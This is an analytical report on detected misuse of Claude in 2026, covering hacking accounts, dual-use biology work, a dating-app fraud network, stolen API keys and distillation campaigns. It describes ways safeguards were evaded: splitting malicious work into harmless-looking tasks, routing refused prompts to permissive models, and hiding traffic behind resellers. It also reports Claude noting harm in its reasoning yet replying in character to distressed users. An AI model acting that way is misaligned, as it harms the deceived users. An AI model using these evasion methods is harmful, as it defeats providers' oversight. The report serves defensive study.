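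Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Two thirds of the accounts (560) were used to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 per cent) were used for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to another inside a network the attacker has already entered.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three elements: how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. They added the elements rather than multiplying them, as conventional formulas do, because a product falls to zero if any element is missing. Multiplying would rate an account that wrote working malware but had no known victim as harmless, just when a provider would most like to step in.

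The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also saw more accounts working inside networks, which suggests that better detection isn't the only cause, but they cannot determine how much of the rise it explains.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but it did not stand out by the usual measures. It used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 was distinguished by the software it had built around the model, which let Claude carry out successive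 stages of an attack with little human help. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this, so a detector that counted techniques would have ranked the group with dozens of less dangerous accounts. Anthropic is now developing signals for chains of autonomous actions.

All 832 accounts in the study had already come to Anthropic's attention, through automated safeguards or its investigators, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to classify. The study leaves out attackers whom nobody detected, so it can't be used to estimate how many escape detection. It also has no comparison group of honest users. Professional security testers write exploits and move through networks too, and without knowing how often they do so on Claude, nobody can estimate how many of them a detector based on these findings would flag.

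The risk scores also call for caution. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account, with an average score of 56.4 against 46.8 for the whole group. But the scoring system gives lateral movement a high weight, which probably explains part of the association. The study is more useful as a description of what detected attackers ask for than as a measure of how common or dangerous AI-assisted hacking has become.

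### When content does not reveal intent

In the hacking cases, an investigator can often determine whether the activity was authorized by asking the network's owner if it agreed to a test. Misuse is harder to identify in biology because the same experiment may help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for such dual-use work.

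In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that could affect how it spreads and escapes the immune system. Such research might improve vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The text suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked all the related exchanges. Anthropic found a platform that was giving dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

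Another grant application passed the classifier. It proposed to find a gene that helps an orthopoxvirus, the group that includes smallpox, resist the immune system, then show that removing the gene weakens the virus in mice. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. The stated aim was to make a virus less harmful, but knowing what the gene does would be equally useful to someone who wanted to keep or strengthen that function.

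In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how a highly lethal bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The results could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early in nature, or help someone create one. Anthropic's classifiers confined this work to its weakest models. The company estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help.

The other two cases involved venoms and toxins. One researcher was designing molecules from animal venoms. The stated goal was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same collection could yield paralysing agents. Another was redesigning toxins under a national research programme and told Claude to keep the descriptions in his progress reports vague. The classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons capable of mass casualties, and these were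 experts working on new compounds.

None of these cases ended with proof of a weapons programme. Anthropic does not claim the scientists intended harm, and it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers who believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

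This problem is harder than the false alarms in the calculation above, where a reviewer who spent enough time on an account could find out whether it was malicious. In biology, the reviewer may know exactly what someone asked and still be unable to tell. A provider then can't measure its false positive rate, and training the classifier on more examples won't help much if nobody can label them correctly.

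Anthropic concludes that providers should offer their models' most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution they have checked. That seems better than using a classifier to infer motives, but someone must still decide which institutions to trust. A military affiliation or a reluctance to name a toxin can be a warning sign in one laboratory but normal practice in another that works on defence.

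### The privacy objection

This kind of monitoring requires a company to examine conversations that its customers may consider private. People give chatbots medical details and business secrets, and most people a detector flags have done nothing wrong. A court can also order the company to hand over stored conversations. In the biology cases, there was the further worry that scientists attracted attention because of where they worked. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

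One reply to the privacy concern is that software does most of the monitoring. In the illustrative calculation, automated checks cover 10 million accounts, but people read only about 186. This protects customers from curious employees, but it gives less protection to the roughly 100 honest customers on the reviewers' list. It also depends on rules about who may open a conversation and why.

Anthropic also limits what it publishes. It anonymised the 832 accounts and withheld the names of the biologists' institutions, their countries and some of the agents they studied, because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. These precautions keep the information from the public, but not from Anthropic or the governments with which it shares its findings. Anthropic regards this sharing as a benefit, and writes that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" that are valuable for defence.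 For someone worried about surveillance, the problem is that a private company is learning foreign scientists' secrets from their working drafts and can decide which authorities to tell.

The argument for keeping records at all is stronger, because a provider that deletes each exchange immediately can only judge requests one at a time. That misses a lot, as the GTG-1002 campaign showed. If Lee's figure is right, no more than about 24 days passed between the first confirmed offensive activity and the end of Anthropic's investigation, so a month of records would have covered the campaign. Slower discoveries, such as the breaches by Gemini that Google took about four months to confirm, would require keeping records longer. A provider could keep full conversations for a month and hold them longer only for accounts already under investigation, so that most customers' conversations are not kept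 permanently.

Some customers pay for zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But researchers on the chikungunya platform kept accessing Claude through partners with such contracts after Anthropic had banned the accounts it knew of. A classifier can still block these requests as they arrive, but an investigator who becomes suspicious a week later has no conversations to review.

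## A fraud network that used several providers at once

In April 2026 a Chinese app studio was running more than 20 dating apps, with names such as DORA, KIRA and LOVIA. It advertised the apps as fully human, but software ran about three quarters of the profiles. Over two weeks, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as more than 4,700 invented people, in conversations with at least 25,000 real people. Anthropic tracks the operation as GTG-15001 and included it in its 10 September threat report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

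The studio earned money by keeping people talking. Each match and message used up part of a user's quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins. Anthropic did not report how much users spent.

### How the studio divided the work

Claude handled the conversations that didn't need a human. When a user wrote to an invented person, the studio's software sent the message to Claude with instructions on which person to play, then passed Claude's reply back to the user. The instructions told Claude never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to lead the conversation through a fixed series of stages.

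Some users doubt a match who never appears on video, so the studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed. These workers took live video calls and followed users back on social media. They wrote few of their own messages. A smaller model from another company proposed three replies and the worker tapped one, which cancelled any reply Claude was about to send. The studio paid the workers per message, call and follow.

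The smaller model also rated the attractiveness of faces and screened photos and voice recordings. A third model, for editing images, produced profile pictures. When no worker was free, the studio's own software generated fake likes and visitors and supplied pre-recorded video. It also tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot.

Other fraudsters combine providers. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation of scam compounds in Southeast Asia, describes companies that build ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude into software for scammers. A scammer who buys this software may not know which model writes his messages, and the model's provider sees the software company as its customer.

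### Why the conversations looked harmless

Anthropic found that the studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary roleplay or companion service. Such services also give the model a name, a life story and an instruction to stay in character, and many people use them knowing that the characters are invented. The fraud consisted of what the studio told its users and how it charged them. Neither appeared in the exchanges, so a flirtatious message in this app could be identical to one in an honest app.

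This account is mostly convincing, but the instructions did contain clues. They forbade the model ever to disclose that it was automated, which an honest companion service has little reason to do, since its customers already know. Some roleplay services may have the same rule to avoid spoiling the story, so the rule alone would not justify a ban. But it would be reason enough to ask the customer for a link to its app, so that a reviewer could compare the app with its advertising.

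In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude also identified the harm in its reasoning (the working text it produces before an answer) but still answered in character. Some of these users had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. A classifier that searched the reasoning for mentions of harm could have alerted Anthropic even when the finished messages showed no sign of it.

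### What each company could have noticed

Anthropic had the best view of the conversations. It could have looked for the same instructions recurring across many accounts, with thousands of personas talking day and night. But the studio reached Claude through Chinese resellers that rotated its access among accounts, so its traffic did not appear to come from one large customer. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through general checks for account abuse. Those checks can identify a fake customer without establishing what the customer is doing.

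The company behind the smaller model received requests to write short replies to dating messages and to rate and screen photos, all of which a legitimate dating app might also send. The image company could have noticed large numbers of portraits, but advertisers and game studios order those too. Neither company had any reason to know that most of the profiles were automated.

Apple and Google, which run the app stores, were better placed to compare the apps with their advertising. To evade their scrutiny, the studio varied the code so that the stores' similarity checks would not link the apps, and one component became active only during a store's review. The studio could also hide the in-app browser that sent payments to outside processors. A reviewer who returned weeks later as an ordinary customer would have had a better chance of seeing the real app.

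A provider sometimes sees much more of a fraud when the fraudsters also use its model for internal work. OpenAI disrupted a scam network that used ChatGPT for office work as well as for its false personas. Some users drafted internal announcements and documented what appeared to be recruitment, immigration status and staff discipline. Such documents can show the provider that an organisation is behind the scam, which the messages to victims hide.

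The companies could detect fraud more reliably by combining weak clues. Suppose one in 1,000 customers running chatbot characters is a fraud, and each of three providers notices a sign that is ten times as common among frauds as among honest customers. A customer who shows one sign has about a 1 per cent chance of being a fraud. If the signs occur independently, a customer who shows all three has about a 50 per cent chance, which is high enough to justify an investigation. But the providers would first have to know that the three accounts belonged to one customer. Resellers conceal this, and rival companies may be reluctant to discuss it.

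### How well splitting the work evades safeguards

Other operations in Anthropic's September report split their work to get past a model's refusals. An Iranian group used free Claude accounts in 16 separate organisations to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The group then divided its projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks and spread them over smaller, later sessions, and the safeguards worked less consistently. Anthropic published no refusal rate for the divided tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

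A weapons group in Yemen likewise split its work across sessions. It ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote guidance software, another did research and a third checked the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests.

The developer of the platform for life-science researchers described in the previous section built a fallback that sent requests Claude would reject to a competitor's more permissive model. He later tested the system with prompts that Claude normally refuses, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described the task as reducing unnecessary refusals. With this kind of routing, a stricter classifier at one company may just send more of the dangerous requests to another. The stricter company also loses evidence, because it no longer receives the prompts that would have raised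 an alarm.

Anthropic caught these cases, and none is a controlled experiment. A proper test would give the same models the same harmful projects, both whole and in pieces, and compare how many they completed. It would also include a condition in which a second, less restricted model did the pieces that the first refused. Without that comparison, the cases show that people split their work and sometimes succeed, but not how often.

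### Who can see and stop what

The studio's choice of resellers determined what Anthropic could see and do. The table shows what is usually possible in each kind of deployment, although contracts vary. Recalling a model means withdrawing it so that nobody can run it.

| Deployment | Who can read the exchanges | Who can identify the user | Who can cut off access | Who can recall the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
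| Provider's own app | The provider | The provider, if the account details are genuine | The provider | The provider |
| Provider's API | The provider and the deployer | The deployer; the provider may know only the deployer | The deployer for one user, the provider for the whole deployer | The provider |
| API with zero data retention | The deployer; the provider's classifiers can check requests only as they arrive | As for the API | As for the API | The provider |
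| Cloud platform | The customer, and for some models the cloud company | The customer; the cloud company may know only the customer | The customer for one user, the cloud company for the customer | The cloud company, which holds the running copy |
| Reseller | The reseller, and the provider without knowing whose they are | The reseller, if anyone | The reseller for one buyer, the provider for the reseller's accounts | The provider |
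| Customer's own servers | The customer | The customer | The customer; the provider has only its contract | The customer, if the provider can make it delete the copy |
| Open weights | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody |

Resellers also make an account's history misleading, which weakens the monitoring sequence described earlier. The account used to draft the orthopoxvirus grant application was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator who treated this as one person's history would have confused the virologist's activity with that of the other customers.

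Buyers can't be sure that a reseller is giving them the model they paid for. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers.

A ban may come too late to matter. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards, for the state intelligence service. Anthropic closed his account, which interrupted his programming, but the finished platform kept working because it runs on local models on its owner's premises.

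### What cloud companies keep

Cloud companies changed their rules repeatedly in 2026. In the spring, Amazon Web Services (AWS) did not store prompts or answers from Bedrock, its service for renting models from several developers. AWS used only software to check for abuse and shared at most classifier metrics with the developers, according to the version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* then in force. AWS runs its own copies of the models in accounts the developers cannot access.

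In June, customers who wanted Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the terms allowed 30 days of retention and human review, with no alternative. By November, according to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS kept exchanges with Fable 5 and its two successors for up to 30 days and could have staff review them, but did not share them with Anthropic. This change gives customers some privacy, but Anthropic can no longer compare those conversations with activity on its own API. If a group uses both services, each company holds only part of the evidence.

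There are exceptions even for these models. Under the November version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, customers in a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention until 31 December 2026. After that AWS will retain their traffic too, though it plans to let them hold the encryption keys and store the records themselves. This could be a good compromise for a hospital, but a dishonest customer might withhold the key or delete the evidence, so its value depends on which customers AWS admits.

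Google Cloud also retained exchanges with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days, under terms published in August 2026, and used its own abuse monitoring to enforce Anthropic's rules. Google may log prompts to its own models to look for abuse. Customers who want nothing kept must take several separate steps, described in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Microsoft staff analyse prompts and answers for harmful content and suspicious patterns, but some customers may apply to change this monitoring. Microsoft warned in 2025 that detection may be less accurate without human review.

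The new retention rules for Claude would not have helped with the dating apps. The studio used older, less capable Claude models, and AWS left its terms for those unchanged. If the studio had rented them through Bedrock, AWS would have kept no conversations for an investigator to read, in April or in November. Longer retention for the most capable models makes sense for biology and hacking, where capability largely determines the danger. Romance fraud needs only a model that writes pleasant messages, which many cheaper models can do.

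### When the account holder is a victim

In the dating case, Anthropic could close the accounts without harming an honest customer. A stolen API key, the secret code that identifies a customer's software to a provider, is harder to handle because the account belongs to an honest customer.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's name for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. During several break-ins, they stole victims' AI keys from the systems of the victims' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a charity. One of them also worked on his online shop for stolen payment cards. Anthropic's own systems were not breached.

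Thieves can resell a stolen key or use it themselves, which bills their computing to the owner and makes their activity look like the owner's. Another attacker, a French-speaking activist, ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. His software switched between them so that his requests blended in with the legitimate owners' requests.

The provider, the owner and the supplier that leaked the key each hold part of the evidence. The provider can see that a key normally used to answer shoppers' questions is now being used to scan networks, perhaps from an unfamiliar address. The owner can see an unexpected bill and confirm that its staff didn't send the requests. The supplier may find signs of the break-in in its logs. If the owner's contract requires zero data retention, the provider won't keep the content of the thief's requests either.

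Responders should cancel the key and leave the rest of the account open. They need a contact at the company who can replace the key quickly, but they should find the leak before anyone issues a new one. Anthropic describes malware that stays on a victim's device and collects new credentials after the provider resets the old ones. Responders should also keep the thief's activity out of any risk score for the account, or the company may later be banned for the thief's attacks.

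### Testing a framework for shared responsibility

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (May 2026) tries to settle such duties in advance. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. CoSAI wants exactly one party to be accountable for the result of each activity, though others may do the work or support it. CoSAI believes that delays in establishing whose fault an incident is also delay the fix.

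CoSAI gives the example of a chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection attack. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility to such attacks, and the cloud company for keeping customers' systems separate. The application's developer is responsible for the controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation using the chatbot for classifying the data and having a response plan. All four want the leak to stop, so a clear division of work should help them.

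The result is less satisfactory for the dating apps.

| Activity | Accountable party under the framework | That party in the dating case |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy and administrative controls | The organisation using the system | The studio |
| Safety systems in the application | The application's developer | The studio |
| Identity and access management | The organisation using the system | The studio |
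| Content filtering and moderation | The model provider | Anthropic and the other model companies, each for its own model |

The first three duties fall to the people committing the fraud, and the fourth falls to companies whose filters had little to detect in any single exchange. CoSAI covers applications that use several models, and makes a platform provider responsible for consistent security controls across them. But in this case the studio's own software connected the models. The resellers fit the framework's description of a platform provider fairly well, but they were helping the studio avoid controls.

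CoSAI's framework is for organisations that intend to meet their obligations, so it cannot be expected to restrain criminals. It leaves penalties and enforcement to contracts and the law. It is more useful in dealing with the stolen key, because it makes the key's owner accountable for managing access and the supplier that built the key into its product accountable for securing the connection. If both had agreed on this beforehand, they would know who must cancel the key and who must look for the leak.

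In the dating case, nobody had the duty of connecting suspicious activity at one model company with activity at another, though honest companies could take it on. CoSAI recognises that separate contracts leave blind spots when nobody oversees the whole system. Its remedy is to assign each component to an owner, but a fraud spread over several components may break no rule that any one owner can check. Although nobody had assigned it the work, Anthropic gave the other AI companies details of how the studio had used their models and sent Apple and Google the evidence about the app stores.

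## The distillation campaigns against Claude in 2026

Several Chinese AI laboratories wanted Claude's answers to train their own models, and were hidden from Anthropic by resellers like those that hid the dating studio. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to distil the model. Anthropic publicly accused three laboratories in February 2026 and seven in September. In October it announced that new safeguards had stopped most of the copying.

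Claude's reasoning is the most valuable material for distillation because a model trained on it can learn the steps as well as the result. Anthropic objects to distillation partly for commercial reasons and partly because a copy gains Claude's abilities without the safeguards against misuse.

### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and Claude's answer. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two US senators about a fourth company, Alibaba. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*, the letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to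 generate 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic's September threat report named seven laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February post | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
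| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

These numbers don't give a growth rate. They cover periods of different lengths, the June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, and Anthropic may have become better at finding the traffic.

The laboratories did not use every exchange as a training example. Zhipu generated over 3 million exchanges in one ten-day period and used most of them to clean up text it had already collected. Other laboratories had Claude grade their models' answers or help with research on new model designs. Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of those answers for training. DeepSeek also forwarded customers' requests to Claude.

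Anthropic made its third disclosure on 12 October. The company said distillers were now extracting 90 to 99 per cent less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### Telling a copier from a heavy user

A high volume of similar requests is weak evidence of distillation on its own, because an insurer sorting a million claims with Claude sends them too. Anthropic's February post gives the example of a request for careful data analysis. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations are suspicious when they come from hundreds of coordinated accounts and all target the same narrow ability.

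The insurer repeats one task because it keeps receiving new claims. A distiller wants examples that cover an ability thoroughly, so it varies the task while keeping the structure of the request. It also concentrates on the abilities most valuable for training a model, such as programming, tool use and logical reasoning. However, honest researchers who compare models do much the same, because a benchmark is a large set of varied questions about one ability, and a researcher may run it on Claude many times.

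Links between accounts are a second kind of evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested to Anthropic that software was spreading the work among them. Any one of these signs can be innocent, since colleagues share an office network and a company may pay for many employees with one card. But there are few innocent explanations for hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers sharing a card, keeping the same schedule and asking for the same type of work.

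Laboratories can obscure both kinds of evidence. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded were probably even harder to recognise by their content, because real people had written them for their own purposes. In that case, Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on evidence from the accounts and the network.

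SenseTime avoided sending some of the requests by buying transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' conversations with Claude. When transcripts are resold this way, the provider can see the original users in its traffic but not the eventual buyer.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax did this to collect conversations for training. That is plausible, but a reseller might also specialise in these models because its customers can't easily buy them elsewhere. So the choice of products is weaker evidence than a record of the conversations being reused.

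### Why limits on single accounts fail

The following averages show why a daily limit on each account does little to prevent distillation. They assume that each laboratory spread its requests evenly over all its accounts and used every account each day.

| Campaign | Exchanges a day | Accounts | Average per account a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days of forwarded requests | Almost 30,000 | 5,380 | Under 6 |
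| Xiaomi, March and April | About 20,000 | About 1,500 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | About 640,000 | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | About 3,500 | About 860 |

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a few emails could easily exceed Moonshot's average. Even Alibaba's peak is within the range of legitimate use. A programmer whose agent sends a request every 30 seconds makes 960 in an eight-hour day, so a limit low enough to stop Alibaba's average account would also stop the programmer.

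If Anthropic had allowed only 100 requests a day per account, Alibaba would have needed 30,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate. With the almost 25,000 accounts mentioned in the June letter, it could still have sent nearly 2.5 million requests a day. The limit would have raised Alibaba's costs, since every account needs an identity and a means of payment, but it would hardly have affected Moonshot.

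Requests were probably spread less evenly across the accounts, so a limit would catch the busiest ones first, but the operators could then move requests to quieter accounts. A provider does better by linking the accounts and adding up their traffic, because a customer with 5,380 accounts in false names is suspicious even if each account does little.

### Tracing the traffic to a laboratory

Shared cards and schedules can show that one operator controls many accounts, but not who the operator is working for, because resellers serve several laboratories at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If Anthropic had attributed every request in the second pool to Alibaba, it would have overstated one campaign and missed two others.

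Anthropic looked for clues in the requests and their metadata. In February it said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared network addresses and, in some cases, received confirmation from other companies that had seen the same actors.

Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while MiniMax was still collecting data, and comparing the timing of the activity with MiniMax's published product plans helped link the campaign to the company. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the user wanted the best available model to distill, though an ordinary reseller's customers might also rush to a new model. The staff profiles are stronger evidence of who ran the campaign.

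Establishing that a laboratory trained a model on what it collected is harder, because training takes place on the laboratory's own computers. Sometimes the laboratories revealed it themselves. SenseTime, for example, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, so Anthropic could see what the transcripts were for. Anthropic also states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. Outsiders can't check most of these findings, because Anthropic describes the traces without publishing the underlying records.

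Google and OpenAI made similar accusations on 12 February, eleven days before Anthropic's first post. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's figure is less than one per cent of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February post, but it covers a single campaign.

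OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. OpenAI described Chinese companies using unauthorised resellers and combining the answers they collected with several further stages of data cleaning and training. According to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, OpenAI had said a year earlier that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models.

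The three accounts agree on the general pattern, and OpenAI and Anthropic both name DeepSeek and describe resellers. The accounts aren't fully independent, since all three companies compete with the laboratories they accuse and some of the evidence passed between companies. Anthropic's disclosures are the most useful to other defenders because they separate the activity by laboratory and period.

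### What Anthropic changed, and what it costs customers

Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can ban the whole network at once. This makes it harder for a laboratory to carry on with its remaining accounts. Mistakes also do more damage, because an honest customer wrongly linked to a network loses access along with it. Some of the resellers' traffic runs on stolen keys, so a linked account may belong to a victim.

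Other measures protect Claude's reasoning. Developers who use the API receive this reasoning encrypted and send it back with the next request, so that Claude can continue where it stopped. Distillers had found ways to make Claude reveal the protected text. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for developers, describes a check that the earlier conversation is unchanged when developers send the reasoning back. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most of the abuse among new accounts.

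The check causes trouble for honest developers whose software edits a conversation partway through. Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so some programs replace earlier messages with a summary. Others add or remove tools. Requests from these programs now produce an error unless the developer rewrites the program or agrees to let the API discard the reasoning. If the reasoning is discarded, Claude continues without it and may produce much more text, which the developer pays for. Anthropic offers replacement functions for the common cases and points out that unchanged conversations are cheaper to process.

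On four of these models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or an account linked to it, can have Claude read it again. This prevents a banned laboratory from using new accounts to reuse the reasoning it collected, and protects honest customers whose transcripts leak. A minor drawback is that someone who switches between unlinked accounts mid-task gets a slower answer.

Claude also summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. This presumably makes transcripts less useful to honest developers too, for example when they want to find out why an agent made a mistake.

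Classifiers screen for requests meant to extract Claude's reasoning. According to ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the current system has two stages, and Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers and bills them for blocked requests. Billing is a sensible way to deter someone from trying thousands of variations to see which succeeds. The September report describes one such test, in which a laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, most of which failed. But a customer whom the classifiers flag by mistake could also have to pay for blocked requests.

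Anthropic asks account owners to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans the accounts of those who fail. In February it also tightened the checks for students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers had often abused the special access these groups receive. Honest people may also fail a check, for instance because they lack an accepted document or don't want to hand one over. A well-funded reseller could pay people with genuine documents to open accounts.

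ANI reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic (a token is a word or part of one). A provider earns money from a distiller who pays with a valid card, so it has a short-term reason not to investigate closely.

### How far to trust the October figures

Anthropic can only count the extraction it recognises, so the measured amount would fall whether a laboratory gave up or found a method that no classifier detects. Some laboratories may also have turned to other models. Zhipu first tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker. That switch would count as a success for Fable's safeguards, but Zhipu still got training material.

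The range is also wide, since a 90 per cent reduction leaves ten times as much as a 99 per cent reduction. If the same percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, between 1.5 and 15 million would remain. The upper figure is close to the total for all three laboratories in February. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges. Laboratories can still train on Claude's final answers, which the measure does not count.

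The company also claims a false positive rate of less than 0.1 per cent, but Reuters and ANI don't specify whether this refers to requests or accounts. If 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests were blocked, a developer whose agent sends 1,000 a day would lose about one of them daily, which is a nuisance. If the rate applied to accounts, about one developer in 1,000 might lose the service, while the rest would notice nothing. In the espionage example, most alarms were false because guilty accounts were rare. That is less of a problem here because distillers open accounts by the thousand.

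An average false positive rate can also hide a group that receives most of the errors. Suppose one honest customer in 100 does work that resembles distillation, such as running benchmarks or studying how models reason. If the classifier flags 5 per cent of this group and no other honest customers, its overall false positive rate is 0.05 per cent, and Anthropic's claim would still be true.

Only Anthropic can currently calculate the false-positive rate, and its result depends on how it decides which flagged customers were honest. Customers know only about their own blocked requests. A cloud company that hosts Claude could check the accounts on its own platform. An independent auditor could do better by judging a random sample of traffic without knowing the classifier's decisions. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, the auditor would have to examine about 3,000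 honest items and find that none had been flagged.

Such an audit would give another outsider access to private conversations. To avoid this, the auditor could recruit developers and researchers known to be honest, ask them to do their normal work through ordinary accounts, and count how often the classifier stops them. The group should include many people who run benchmarks, since they are the most likely to reveal a problem.

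### The dispute over calling it theft

Nobody in the dispute objects to distillation itself. In its issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, credits authorised distillation with making models small enough to run on personal devices. The Forum says that covert access and a breach of the developer's terms typically make distillation "adversarial".

American officials and companies have used stronger words. In its February report, Google called the practice a form of intellectual property theft. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of "stealing proprietary US technology" to build Kimi K3, a new open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts rejected the accusation as political or reckless.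 They argued that nobody holds copyright in a model's output and that officials had offered too little evidence.

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's letter when Liu wrote about it in February, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters in October. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to a Chinese state newspaper by 25 June. They quote Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a widely used way to compress models and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder. Anthropic also named SenseTime less than three months later.

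Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, who joked that his company must have trained K3 in a record 15 days, because Anthropic's Fable model became public on 1 July and K3 followed on 15 July. This is a fair objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable alone. It doesn't rule out using Fable's answers late in training, and Amazon's cloud customers were already being offered Fable in June. It also doesn't address the other Claude models. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot sent the vast majority of its forwarded requests to Opus, so the White House may have been right about distillation but wrong to single out Fable.

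China's commerce ministry responded to a US government advisory on 9 September. It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

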